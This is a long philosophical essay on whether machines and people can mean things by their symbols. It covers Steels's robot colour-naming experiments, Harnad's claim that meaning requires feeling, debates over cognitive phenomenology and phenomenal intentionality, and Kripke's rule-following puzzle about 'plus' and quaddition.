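The AI researcher Luc Steels and his students in Brussels and Paris built experiments with real robots. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008) calls a symbol grounded if there is a method for deciding which things it applies to, such as a program that classifies camera images. By that standard Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s, had grounded symbols. It could obey a command to go into the next room and approach the big pyramid. But its programmers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" should refer to, so Steels thought the meanings were the programmers' rather than the robot's. He said the same of later robots that learned words from examples, because people had chosen the examples and supplied the language.

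His own robots had to invent both the categories and the words. The team began with swivelling cameras, went on to Sony's dog-like AIBO and then used its QRIO, a humanoid robot about 60 centimetres tall. Several agents, each a program with its own memory, could take turns in one body. The agents started without any colour categories or words, and once an experiment began, nobody intervened. In the colour guessing game, two robots walk up to a table with coloured samples on it, and a round goes like this:

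1. One robot, picked at random as the speaker, chooses a sample.
2. The speaker looks for a category that fits this sample and none of the others. Each category consists of a typical colour and a region of similar colours around it. If no category will do, the speaker creates a new one.
3. The speaker says its word for the category. If it has none, it strings together random syllables, such as "wabado" or "bolima".
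4. The hearer looks up the word, finds the sample that best fits its own category for it, and points.
5. The round succeeds if the hearer has pointed to the sample the speaker chose.

If the hearer doesn't know the word, it uses the feedback after the failed round to guess what the word meant. Each agent also keeps a score for every link between a word and a category. Success raises the score of the link the agents used and lowers the scores of competing links, while failure lowers the score of the link they used. Suppose some agents call a shade of blue "wabado" and others call it "bolima". If "wabado" succeeds slightly more often, agents use it more, which gives it more chances to succeed, until they stop using "bolima". The categories have scores too, so the agents also come to divide up the colours more similarly.

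In a population of 20 agents, success rose from the level of chance to almost every round. For comparison, Steels reports that agents that only had to tell the samples apart, without talking about them, also learned to do so, but their categories varied much more from one agent to another. So conversation made the agents' categories more alike, as well as giving them words for those categories. Steels concluded that the symbol grounding problem was solved, because the robots had produced their own categories, connected them to the world through their own cameras and agreed on words for them, without a human teacher.

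The experiment shows that machines can set up a shared vocabulary for what their cameras detect. But its words, such as "wabado" for a kind of colour, are labels, and Harnad said in 1990 that a set of labels doesn't mean anything until the labels combine into descriptions. Cangelosi, in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, finds that the step from labels for things to relations between symbols most needs research. Steels's team had made a start on it, with robots that developed words for spatial relations and a way to mark whose point of view they were using.

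### Nothing built in

Taddeo and Floridi had set a stricter standard three years before Steels's announcement. Under their "zero semantical commitment condition", a solution cannot rely on any meanings that the machine has from the start or that someone who already understands a language puts in later. The designers may supply cameras, motors, memory and learning procedures, as long as none of these contains meanings. Taddeo and Floridi tested eight proposals and found that none met the condition.

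Harnad's proposal was one of the eight. If a network learns "horse" from corrections, the people who correct it already know which animals are horses. If it looks for patterns without a teacher, its designers still have to bias it toward some features and check whether the groups it finds make sense. The review also covers a guessing game that Paul Vogt developed from work with Steels. Taddeo and Floridi objected that this game assumes robots whose symbols are already grounded, and that adding more learners doesn't help anyone learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary.

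That complaint has less force against the colour game, in which the agents create their categories as they play. But its designers decided the robots should try to agree on a sample, and wrote the rule that rewards them for agreeing. Taddeo and Floridi rejected another learning program for this reason, because its programmer had set its goals and rewards. They also thought simulated evolution wouldn't help, since a programmer decides which machines count as fit. Steels says something is meaningful if it matters in some way, such as for survival or for keeping a job. It is hard to see how the colour of a sample matters to a robot that loses nothing by pointing to the wrong one.

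The mushroom forager is better off here, because poison corrects mistakes even if nobody knows anything about mushrooms. We could build a robot that has to find its own electricity and stops working when it fails. Its designers would still have chosen to make it depend on electricity, but natural selection made us depend on food, and nobody doubts for that reason that our thoughts about food mean something. Taken strictly, the condition may also exclude children, who are born with a tendency to notice some features and whose parents correct their words. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (Müller, 2015) argues that nothing can satisfy it, including the solution that Taddeo and Floridi later proposed.

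The condition and Steels's complaint about Shakey both concern where a robot's meanings came from, while Harnad's tests concern only what the robot can do now. If engineers copied every filter and word from a T3 robot into a new one, the copy would pass T3 on its first day without having learned anything, and it would go on picking out cats whether or not anyone read its symbols. Shakey's connection to pyramids also worked without a reader once its programmers had made it. On Harnad's account, Shakey fell short because it could do so little, not because of who wrote its program. Harnad's seems the better account of what keeps a word connected to things, although Dretske would not accept it for the copied robot, because he thought that a new machine has no meanings of its own.

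Even a robot that satisfied everyone about its history might have no experience. In *A Machine Incarnation of an Old Philosophical Problem* (1991), Harnad wrote that no Turing test can guarantee that a body has a mind, and that nothing in the explanation of how a machine passes requires it to have one. In 1993 he wrote that nobody can prove grounding to be either necessary or sufficient for meaning, though he was willing to bet that a T3 robot would have a mind and mean something by its words. We can fully explain why the robot says "wabado" by tracing how light from a blue sample reaches the camera and which category it falls into, without mentioning what blue looks like to the robot or whether it looks like anything.

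## Two listeners, one of whom understands French

Jacques, who speaks only French, and Jack, who speaks only English, listen to the same news bulletin in French. Both hear the same sounds, but only Jacques learns that the trains are on strike. In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson used this pair to ask whether Jack's experience also lacks something that Jacques's has. Nobody can settle this question for the robots that invented "wabado", because nobody knows whether they experience anything, but with people we can at least start from what they report.

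Strawson thinks that the two experiences differ, and that sound and imagery don't explain the whole difference. Understanding the news is part of what listening is like for Jacques. Philosophers call this *cognitive phenomenology*, experience that belongs to thinking rather than to sensation, imagery or emotion. In a later lecture, *Cognitive phenomenology*, Strawson calls the experience of words as meaning something "meaning-experience".

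But the speech may not sound the same to both listeners. Jack probably hears an almost unbroken stream of noise, while Jacques hears separate words. Jacques may also picture a crowded platform and feel annoyed about tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) lists several philosophers, among them Eric Lormand, Michael Tye and Peter Carruthers, who think that ordinary differences like these fully explain how the two experiences differ. *On What We Experience When We Hear People Speak* (2016) defends a position closer to Strawson's, that a fluent listener perceives what people say much as we see an object as a cup, and that grasping the meaning is part of the experience.

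Other examples try to keep sound and imagery constant. Uriah Kriegel imagines two languages whose words look and sound alike, so that the same passage is a report of a distant war in one and a bedtime story in the other. Both listeners now hear separate words, but they will still picture different things. Terence Horgan and John Tienson use a single reader and the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. The reader has the same words in mind on both readings, but may again picture different things.

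Jack's and Jacques's experiences plainly differ, but the difference could have many causes. Angela Mendelovici's example goes furthest in ruling out causes other than the thought itself. A chiliagon has a thousand sides and a megagon has a million, and both look like circles. Suppose a woman mistakenly uses the word "megagon" for chiliagons. She looks at a chiliagon and thinks "that's a megagon", while you look at a megagon and think the same words. Your images and words match hers, so any difference in experience must come from the thought. But it is much less obvious here that there is a difference, and nobody can have both experiences and compare them.

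Introspection hasn't settled the matter either. Charles Siewert describes a friend asking, "Did you bring the book?" For a moment he has no idea which book she means, and then he realises, without any words or pictures coming to mind. His opponents say they find less in such moments. Robert Wilson tried thinking that George Bush was President, and television images of a speech came with the thought. After doodling and wandering round the room, he had the same thought again, this time with nothing distinctive about it. If Wilson is right, the same thought can come with quite different experiences. That is a problem for the view that each thought has its own experience, but someone could still hold that several different experiences can carry one thought.

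According to *The Nature of Cognitive Phenomenology*, the current debate is not about whether some experience goes with thinking and understanding, but about what kind of experience it is and what theoretical role it has. On its role, there are three claims that people easily run together:

- Accompaniment: when people mean or understand something, there is something it is like for them to do so.
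- Necessity: without experience, nothing means anything by its symbols.
- Sufficiency: having the right experience is enough for meaning.

Even if Strawson is right about what listening is like for Jacques, comparing him with Jack can show only that the experience accompanies understanding. Sweating accompanies running too, but someone who didn't sweat could still run. We still need a reason to think that the experience does more than accompany the understanding.

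### What it takes to mean that the cat is on the mat

Harnad (2011), in *Doing, Feeling, Meaning and Explaining*, argues that feeling is necessary for meaning. He begins with the sentence "I've lost a pound", which can be about money or weight. A listener may need context to tell which is meant, but the speaker doesn't. Harnad says that meaning one feels different from meaning the other. The difference is subtle and hard to describe, but he thinks it is as real as the difference between seeing two colours.

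He supports this with a comparison from psychophysics, the study of which differences between sensations people can detect. People judge whether two reds are the same by how they look. We also constantly tell meanings apart in conversation, and Harnad would find it surprising if we felt the differences between reds but not those between meanings. Speech would then resemble blindsight, in which people with certain brain damage say they see nothing but can still point to what is in front of them. In this imagined condition, which he calls "blind semantics", a speaker would take in and produce the right words, as Searle does in the Chinese room, with no idea what they were about.

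The comparison is weaker than it looks because a machine can also tell things apart, and Harnad insists that it could do so without feeling anything. So our skill in telling meanings apart is no evidence that we feel them, and he has to rely on readers to find the feeling in themselves.

His account of meaning has three ingredients:

meaning = grounding + semantic interpretability + feeling

When someone says that the cat is on the mat, the sentence belongs to a system in which they can also say that the mat is on the cat, or that the cat isn't on the mat, and all these sentences can be interpreted consistently. The speaker can also find cats and mats, see whether one is on the other, and deal with them in ways that fit the sentences. A robot might manage all of this. Harnad adds that it must feel like something to say the sentence and mean it, since otherwise the speaker is only behaving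 as if they meant it. In 1990 he had thought grounding might fail to provide subjective meaning, but by 2011 he no longer called anything "meaning" without that feeling.

Masi (2024) defends a similar view in *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience*. He grants that a body, cameras and human feedback may make a machine better at using symbols, but argues that they don't explain why a symbol should mean anything *to* the machine. He concludes that meaning of this kind plausibly requires experience.

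The philosopher John Campbell thought Harnad was wrong about how experience contributes to meaning. In his view, blind semantics leaves out the link between words and perception. Someone who had never experienced a colour might still use colour words correctly, because some unconscious system in the brain responded to the right surfaces, but Campbell said that such a person wouldn't know what they were talking about. He thought that once a speaker grasps what words mean, connects them with sensory experience and has some emotional life, it will feel like something to mean things. He called this feeling an "epiphenomenon", a by-product of grasping meaning. He also asked what the feeling was supposed to be, and whether, when someone stuck with a pin says "That hurt", the pain is the feeling of meaning it.

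In a reply he reposted as *Unfelt Grounding* (2018), Harnad answered that being hurt feels different from saying "That hurt" and meaning it, though the second feeling may draw on the first. He also said that Campbell was assuming that people need experience to do what they do with words, when nobody can explain why they would. But he conceded that the feeling of meaning that the cat is on the mat may be mostly the feeling of recognising and imagining cats and mats.

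That concession helps Campbell. Campbell and Harnad agree that a being without any experience would mean nothing. They disagree about a speaker who has seen plenty of cats but says the sentence while thinking about something else. Campbell can say that this speaker means it as much as anyone does. Harnad has to say that the speaker either still has some faint feeling of meaning it or doesn't quite mean it. People often talk while thinking about something else, and we don't usually conclude that they meant less by what they said, so Campbell's version fits ordinary speech better.

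### How much aboutness comes from experience

Many philosophers who have never worked on symbol grounding also give experience a central place in meaning. *Phenomenal intentionality* is aboutness that experience constitutes. Someone who has the visual experience of a red cube thereby represents a red cube. No cube needs to be there, and nobody needs to interpret the experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three claims about how far this goes, which differ over a case such as a sleeping person's belief that grass is green:

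| Form | What it claims | The sleeper's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Experience constitutes some aboutness | May owe nothing to experience |
| Moderate | Experience constitutes some aboutness, and all the rest depends on it at least in part | Gets its content partly from conscious states |
| Strong | Experience constitutes all aboutness | Is not really about anything |

Relatively few philosophers hold the strong form. The weak form has many supporters, including some who want to explain experience in terms of aboutness rather than the other way round. "Phenomenal intentionality theory" usually means the moderate form.

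Moderates disagree about how the sleeper's belief depends on experience. Searle says the belief is a disposition to have conscious thoughts and gets its content from those thoughts. Others say it gets its content from its place in a network that includes conscious states. Kriegel says the belief is about grass if a perfectly rational interpreter who knew all the other facts would read it that way, and that it gets its meaning from the interpreter's own conscious thoughts. This resembles Lewis's account of Karl, but Lewis used his "mighty knower" only to dramatise the problem, whereas Kriegel needs the interpreter's experience as the source of the meaning. It is strange that a sleeping person's belief should depend on the experience of an interpreter who may not exist.

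Harnad's view doesn't quite match any of these. All three forms imply that experience alone is enough for some states to be about something, while Harnad claims only that experience is one of three things meaning requires. In another respect he goes further than the moderates, who don't have to claim that experience is necessary for every possible mind. Their theory, as the encyclopedia defines it, covers all actual aboutness but leaves open whether there could have been beings whose states were about things without any connection to experience.

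### A duplicate with the same experiences

Horgan and Tienson's main argument, published in 2002, starts from what experiences are like. If you see a red pen on a table with a chair behind it, you see the red as the colour of a thing, at some distance from you, in a room. You don't first experience a patch of redness and then work out that there is a pen. They conclude that the experience can't be separated from what it presents. They make the converse claim about conscious thoughts. There is something it is like to wonder whether to cook meatloaf for dinner, and they think this experience can't be separated from what you are wondering.

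Now imagine a creature that has had exactly your experiences throughout its life, whatever its body and surroundings are like. Horgan and Tienson argue in steps:

1. The creature's perceptions present the same things as yours, because experiences carry their content with them.
2. It has the same feeling of accepting what it seems to see, so it shares your beliefs about what is in front of you.
3. It also has your experiences of wondering, judging and wanting. Together with the shared perceptual beliefs, these give it many of your other beliefs.
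4. So a great deal of what your mind is about depends on experience alone.

An example is a brain in a vat, which a computer stimulates exactly as the world stimulates an ordinary person's brain. When the ordinary person believes she is on a beach sipping a frappé, it seems natural to say that the brain falsely believes the same about itself. Wilson objects that this judgement comes from theory and that many opponents won't share it. Neander and Papineau, for instance, say that Swampman's experiences aren't about anything, so they would reject step 1.

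Even if every step holds, the argument supports only the weak form. Many states could be about things because of experience without all the others depending on it. Sharing both experience and content also doesn't show which depends on which, a point Brie Gertler made against a related argument of Siewert's. Perhaps having a certain content automatically produces a certain experience. The two would then always occur together, as Horgan and Tienson say, but the experience would not be the source of the content.

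### The evening star and the morning star

Searle's argument is meant to reach the moderate form. It relies on the fact that we always represent a thing in some particular way, which he calls the representation's *aspectual shape*. "Hesperus" is an old name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star, and both are Venus. Someone who doesn't know this can believe that Hesperus is bright without believing that Phosphorus is. The two beliefs are about the same planet but have different aspectual shapes.

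Searle argues that only consciousness can give a state its aspectual shape, which is the way it represents its object. Beliefs about Hesperus and beliefs about Phosphorus are caused by the same planet, and he thinks that facts about neurons and behaviour also leave open how the person is representing it. If every state that is about something has an aspectual shape, then on his view an unconscious belief about Hesperus must get its shape from the conscious thoughts it would produce.

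The difference between representing Venus as Hesperus and representing it as Phosphorus could be unconscious. Someone who wants to see Hesperus goes outside at dusk, and someone who wants to see Phosphorus gets up before dawn. A robot could have two files on Venus with different instructions for finding it, and could fail to connect them. Robert Van Gulick made a broadly similar reply to Searle. He thought that Searle had built consciousness into the notion of aspectual shape from the start, and that if the notion were more neutral, things other than consciousness could explain aspectual shape. Searle needs to show that files and habits never settle exactly how a thing is represented, which leads to the argument from definite content and the meaning of "plus".

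Among other critics, Martin Davies allowed that Searle might be right about one kind of aboutness, but thought that scientists who study the mind also use kinds that don't depend on consciousness. Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that no reading of "a state that could become conscious" makes Searle's claim both plausible and strong enough to threaten what those scientists do. David Pitt, who defends the strong form, objected that Searle can't consistently say that only experience gives a state its content and that a state nobody is experiencing has content.

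### Knowing how to go on

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a more basic objection. In *Philosophical Investigations* he describes someone watching another person write the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29. Suddenly the watcher says, "Now I can go on." Perhaps the formula n² + n − 1 occurred to him. Perhaps he noticed that the gaps are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or just thought the series was easy. Wittgenstein denies that any of these events is the understanding. The formula could occur to someone who had no idea how to use it. We say the watcher has understood if he can continue with 41 and 55, and we may take it back if he can't.

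Understanding also lasts in a way that experiences don't. Wittgenstein asks whether people know how to play chess all the time or only while they are making a move. The question sounds silly because knowing chess is an ability, which people have even while asleep. Jacques understands French all day, though the bulletin takes only ten minutes. If he felt strongly that he was following it but couldn't answer a single question about it afterwards, we would say he had only seemed to understand.

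People do have such illusions. Harnad alludes to a story that Bertrand Russell took from William James, about a man who, under laughing gas, felt that he knew the secret of the universe. He managed to write it down, and later found that his note was about a smell of petroleum.

The philosopher William Robinson applied the point to the Chinese room. Suppose someone passes Searle a note in Chinese telling him to press the green button whenever he wants a hamburger. Following his rules, he sends back a polite reply saying that he will. Hours later he is desperately hungry, but he doesn't think to press the button. Robinson thought this was enough to show that Searle hadn't understood the note, whatever he felt. In the comments collected in *Minds, Brains and Turing*, Harnad (2011) agreed that Searle's failure to act shows that something is missing, but denied that this is how Searle knows he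 doesn't understand. Harnad's reason was that Searle can tell at once that the symbols mean nothing to him, without waiting until he gets hungry.

Wittgenstein's examples are strong evidence that a feeling of understanding is not sufficient for understanding. They are much weaker evidence against Harnad, who also requires the ability to deal with cats and mats. Refuting him would take an example of someone who has that ability but feels nothing at all. Wittgenstein's watcher, who perhaps only thinks "That's easy", still feels something. The sleeping chess player is closer to a counterexample, as are beliefs that nobody is thinking about.

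### Beliefs that nobody is feeling

Five minutes ago you probably believed that monkeys like bananas, although you weren't thinking about monkeys. The belief had content by the usual standard, since it could be true or false, but having it didn't feel like anything.

Strawson accepts the consequence and has argued that having a belief is being disposed to have certain conscious thoughts, which have content, rather than being in a state that itself has content. Searle says instead that the disposition has content because of the thoughts it would produce. These views may differ mainly in what they call "content", but both have trouble with people who are unaware of some of their beliefs. A manager might sincerely think that women are as able as men whenever the subject comes up, yet never promote one. We would naturally say that he has a sexist belief he is unaware of. If his beliefs depended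 only on the conscious thoughts he is disposed to have, he would have an egalitarian one. Kriegel's ideal interpreter can handle this case better because the interpreter also considers whom he promotes.

Harnad uses the word "belief" only for what someone is currently feeling. In *Making Sense of Sensing*, he says that the brain does a lot of work we don't feel and then "delivers" the result. For example, when you try to remember a name, it comes to you a moment later, but you have no idea how you found it. On his view, only receiving the result feels like something, and the unfelt work before it is no more mental than what goes on in a toaster.

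Some people deny even that. One of Harnad's correspondents, Judith Economos, said that wondering whether it will rain next Thursday feels no different to her from wondering whether it will rain next Wednesday, because neither feels like anything. She just knows which day she was wondering about. Harnad replied that she was like an eyewitness who reports not having seen anything, and asked how she knows she is having the thought if nothing about it is felt. He maintained that believing it is Tuesday feels different from believing it is Wednesday, though less intensely than red feels different from blue. *Making Sense of Sensing* includes the complaint that he has made this true by definition, by using "feeling" for any awareness. Harnad admitted that the disagreement might be only about terminology.

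Strawson agreed with Harnad in substance but thought "feeling" was the wrong word, because people take it to mean a kind of sensation. If we say "experience" instead, Economos's testimony counts against a sensation of Thursday but perhaps not against any experience of thinking about it. Harnad compared their disagreement to the dispute among early psychologists over whether there can be thought without images. Those psychologists trusted introspection and never settled the question, which is a reason not to put much weight on either Economos's report or Harnad's.

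Harnad also has an argument that doesn't depend on introspective reports. Two beliefs may lead to different behaviour later, but I know now whether I believe it is Tuesday. He thinks I could know this only through a difference in feeling. Pitt makes a similar argument about how people know what they are thinking. Joseph Levine suggests instead that someone who thinks it is Tuesday may simply come to represent themselves as thinking it, without inferring this from a feeling or anything else. A computer can keep a record of which program it is running, so the idea is at least coherent. Pitt replied that Levine's explanation works only if thoughts have an experience of their own.

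Experiments present a further difficulty. People shown a red patch too briefly to notice it may afterwards respond faster to the word "dead", which rhymes with "red", than to "glue". If the patch is blue, they may respond faster to "glue". David Rosenthal takes such results as evidence that people can perceive a colour unconsciously. Harnad replies that their brains have merely detected it, as a sensor might. But the detection affects how they deal with words, and a brain that detected red when the patch was blue would seem to have made a mistake. Some phenomenal intentionality theorists answer that it is useful to treat such states as if they represented things, though strictly speaking they don't. This view is consistent, but it means giving up much of what psychologists seem to have discovered about unconscious representation.

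### Elms and beeches

In 1975 Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He had the same idea of both, a large tree that loses its leaves in autumn. Yet when he used the word "elm", he was talking about elms, and if he had pointed to a beech and called it an elm, he would have been wrong. His word refers to elms because of the trees themselves and the people who can recognise them, to whom he would defer if they corrected him, not because of anything in his experience.

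In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice has a brother called Bob. On a distant copy of the Earth, Twin Alice has had exactly the same experiences all her life and also has a brother called Bob. Each thinks, "Bob is happy". Each woman's thought is true if her own brother is happy, whatever the mood of the other Bob. Their thoughts are therefore true in different circumstances, so experience doesn't settle everything about what a thought is about.

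Many phenomenal intentionality theorists reply that each thought has two contents. Experience provides one that both women share, roughly that the person known around here as Bob is happy. The other also depends on each woman's surroundings, which determine which Bob that is. Others say there is only the shared content, which is true or false only relative to a context, just as "It's raining" is true in one town and false in another. Katalin Farkas holds this view and thinks a theory of aboutness needs nothing more. On either reply, experience alone doesn't make Alice's thought about her own brother.

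The replies are less natural for the elm. Putnam's idea of an elm differs from his idea of a beech only in the word, so the content his experience provides would be something like "the kind of tree that people call 'elm'". That description is connected with elms almost entirely through other people's knowledge, and Putnam's own experience contributes only the sound of a name.

Harnad held that grounding, not feeling, determines what a word refers to. But "elm" is a difficult case for grounding too, because Putnam couldn't tell which trees were elms. Harnad can treat "elm" as he treated "zebra", as a word connected to the world by a description, in this case one that mentions people who can identify elms. That seems right, but it means that much of the grounding for Putnam's word is in other people.

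### The copyist

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, imagines someone who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copyist is awake, sees every stroke and draws each sign on purpose. An Egyptologist may read the result as a prayer, but the copyist hasn't said anything. Krzanowski concludes that consciousness isn't sufficient for meaning, even in someone acting deliberately. He thinks the copyist would also need a commitment to what the signs say, so that the copyist could be right or wrong about it and recognise a mistake.

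Like Jack, the copyist experiences the signs but lacks whatever experience goes with understanding them. So the example refutes the idea that a conscious being must mean whatever symbols it produces. It doesn't refute Horgan and Tienson, who think that *particular* experiences carry particular contents. They would say that the copyist's experience has content, since it presents a bird-shaped sign next to a wavy line and could be wrong about that in bad light. A counterexample to their view would be someone whose experience was exactly like an Egyptologist's but who wasn't thinking about a prayer. The man under laughing gas had a sense of understanding, but nothing in the story suggests that his experience matched that of someone who knew a secret.

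Krzanowski says the example is not meant to show whether experience is necessary. But the example does matter for machines, because even if someone proved that a machine was conscious, we would still have to find out whether it understood its own words or only experienced producing them.

### What feeling adds

Harnad admits that no test can show whether a T3 robot has a mind, and this applies to feeling too. He thinks the doubt would remain even if engineers also copied everything that happens inside a brain. He finds it far-fetched that such a robot would feel nothing, but he can't say why it would have to feel.

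He also thinks nobody will ever explain what feeling adds. His point that an unfeeling mechanism could do what pain does holds for feeling in general. Physicists have found no separate mental force, and ordinary causes seem to leave nothing for one to cause. The neuroscientist Anil Seth replied that life once looked just as mysterious, until biologists explained growth, metabolism and reproduction. Harnad answered that life had always been a matter of what living things do, so explaining that was enough. He says feeling is different because it remains unexplained even after we have explained what living things do.

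The lack of a test doesn't make the thesis false, but it does limit what we can do with it. Julius Caesar had either an even or an odd number of hairs on the morning he died, and we will never find out which. Similarly, if meaning requires experience, a robot that says "The cat is on the mat" either means it or doesn't, and we may be unable to tell.

Harnad's view of explanation is more damaging. Jacques took the bus the next morning because he had understood that the trains were on strike. On Harnad's account, his ability to connect the French words with trains and timetables fully explains why he took the bus, and the feeling contributes nothing that we could ever identify. So if feeling is part of meaning, we never need that part to explain what people do by what they understood. Other defenders of phenomenal intentionality can avoid this problem if they think that an experience is a brain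 process, since they can then say that it has all the effects the process has. But they then have to explain why a robot's processes, with the same effects, wouldn't serve just as well.

Robinson pressed this point with the example of a robot that by stipulation feels nothing. It has done his shopping for years and knows the bus schedules and which products are reliable. It tells him that it has connected his new speakers to the receiver, and it has. Robinson found it incredible that such a robot wouldn't know what "speaker" means. He thought that feelings matter to whether we may dismantle the robot, but not to whether it understands. Harnad replied that by "understanding" he *means* having the capacity and also feeling, which clarifies his position but gives Robinson no reason to adopt it. In *Mental Reality*, Strawson likewise holds that only a being with experience can have mental properties,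 and he acknowledges that he is expounding an intuition, not offering an argument.

The intuition comes from our own case, where it is hard to imagine meaning something without any experience. But each of us has only ever meant things while conscious, so our own case can't show what would be left of meaning without experience. Other people's testimony doesn't help either, because if Harnad is right about mechanisms, a Jacques who felt nothing would also have told us how different the news sounded to someone who understood it.

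## Whether experience settles that "plus" means addition

Besides appealing to intuition, some defenders of phenomenal intentionality argue that our thoughts have definite contents, that physical facts could never make them so definite, and that experience must therefore do it. One of their main examples, the word "plus", comes from *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), in which the philosopher Saul Kripke set out a puzzle he had found in Wittgenstein's later work.

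Suppose that Nora has done plenty of sums but has never had to add a number as large as 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers "125". A sceptic tells her that if she wants to use "plus" as she always has, she should have said "5". The sceptic suggests that she has always used the word for *quaddition*, a function that we can write as ⊕:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
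x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise.

| Question | Addition | Quaddition | Nora's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 10 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 31 + 25 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| 56 + 56 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 | 125 |

All her answers before today fit both functions. The choice of 57 doesn't matter, because there is always some number larger than any a person has added.

The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and asks only whether Nora used to mean addition by "plus". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic doesn't question her memory, and even gives her access to every fact about her past mind and behaviour. If none of those facts makes it true that she meant addition, she didn't definitely mean it, and the same reasoning will apply to what she means now. Kripke thought this suggestion was wild and surely false, but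 if it is false, some fact must make it false. That fact has to pick out addition for every pair of numbers and, Kripke thought, show why "125" is what Nora *should* say.

### Looking for the fact

In *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Sider lists several things besides Nora's own past answers that might settle what she means by "plus". One is that she intends to mean what other people mean, and other people have added 68 and 57 before. This rules out a function that departs from addition at 57. But people have only ever added finitely many pairs of numbers, so the sceptic can choose a function that departs from addition only at numbers larger than any of these.

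Nora will probably say that she learned a rule, not a list of answers. To add x and y, you count out x marbles, count out y more, combine the two heaps and count them all. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant *quount*, which is the same as counting except that the result for a heap made from two others is always 5 if either had 57 marbles or more. The formal rules for "0", "s" and "+" don't settle what she meant either. One of them turns any "x + sy" into "s(x + y)", and the sceptic can suggest that "any" used to cover only rows of fewer than 57 "s". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* describes this as a regress, since every rule Nora cites needs another rule to fix how she understood it.

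She could also point out that she would have said "125" if someone had asked her last year. On this proposal, to mean addition is to be disposed to answer such questions with the sum. That rules out the original version of quaddition. But some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to answer questions about them. Kripke's sceptic therefore switches to a function that matches addition for all the numbers she could manage in her lifetime and gives 5 for the rest. Everything she would ever say fits both functions. A calculator with an eight-digit display has the same limitation. Cummins asked only for an interpretation that matches the machine's behaviour, and within eight digits both addition and a suitable variant of quaddition match it.

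The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also cover situations that will never happen. A glass would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass would still be the same sort of glass there, whereas a Nora who could deal with numbers of any length might need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody concludes that she has the potential to be world champion. Kripke had said that we have no idea what someone with so much extra brain would do, and that she might go insane. We could stipulate that she would carry out her intention to add, but the sceptic is asking whether she has that intention.

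Dispositions also include bad habits. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith always forgets to carry, so he says that 19 and 19 make 28. We want to say that he is adding badly, but if his dispositions settle what he means, he is correctly working out some other function. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that we should count only what people say when they are clear-headed, which excludes answers they give when drunk or exhausted, for example. That removes many slips, but Smith may forget to carry even when he is clear-headed. Kripke's deeper complaint was that a disposition shows what Nora will say, not what she should say. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning involves this kind of "should", but the problem of very long numbers remains either way.

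Kripke questioned whether a particular feeling could make "plus" mean addition. He compared it to a special headache that comes on whenever someone thinks of the plus sign, and asked how a headache could help anyone choose between "125" and "5". A mental picture has the same problem. *The view that introspectible mental states determine meaning*, a note on Arif Ahmed's book about Kripke, gives the example of someone who pictures a cube whenever they say "cube". The same picture could also represent a prism, so it doesn't settle whether they should call other prisms cubes.

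Kripke's sceptic concludes that nobody has ever meant anything by any word. Kripke called this "insane and intolerable". He suggested, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that instead of looking for a fact about Nora alone, we may say she means addition if her answers agree with ours often enough. This describes fairly well how people decide what a child has learned. But it relies on a rule for when we may say such things, and as Boghossian and others have objected, the sceptic can ask which rule that is.

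### Rabbits and rabbit parts

W. V. Quine had raised a similar problem in 1960 for words about things. Suppose a linguist hears people say a word whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part", a part still attached to the rabbit. A rabbit and its undetached parts are always present together, so nobody can point to one without pointing to the other. The linguist could point to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot and ask whether they are the same one, since the rabbit is the same but the parts are different. But the answer helps only if the linguist already knows which of the speakers' words means "same".

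It is harder to rule out that "rabbit" refers to undetached rabbit parts than that "lemon" refers to a spoon, one of the rival readings in Putnam's permutation argument. A causal connection between the word "rabbit" and the animal rules out spoons but not parts of the animal. A robot that passed Harnad's T3 test could find a rabbit in long grass and name it, but it would also have found undetached rabbit parts. An appeal to natural selection meets the same difficulty, because a fox that catches a rabbit also catches its parts.

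### The argument from definite content

George Graham, Terence Horgan and John Tienson think that experience solves both problems. Pautz, in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, sets out their argument in steps, which come to this:

1. There are definite facts about what we think and mean.
2. The physical facts, including facts about behaviour and surroundings, don't settle them.
3. If the physical facts don't settle them, only the experience of thinking can.
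4. So the experience of thinking settles what we think and mean.

In support, they say that thinking "Lo, a rabbit" feels different from thinking "Lo, a collection of undetached rabbit parts". They mean a difference in cognitive phenomenology, not in the sounds or images that come with a thought. David Pitt and Strawson argue similarly. Strawson thinks experience can make it definite that someone is thinking about the number two, and on how it does this he writes, "It just can."

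Horgan and Graham consider it obvious that our thoughts are generally definite. Pautz points out that this sits awkwardly with their own theory. Imagine a community exactly like ours in its language, its behaviour, and everything people see, hear and picture, but without any special experience of thinking. On Horgan and Graham's theory, many of these people's thoughts would be indefinite, yet they would insist as sincerely as we do that their thoughts were obviously definite. So if the theory is right, being sure that our thoughts are definite is poor evidence that they are. Pautz adds that our beliefs about what we can see might be definite while our beliefs about electrons or arithmetic are much less so.

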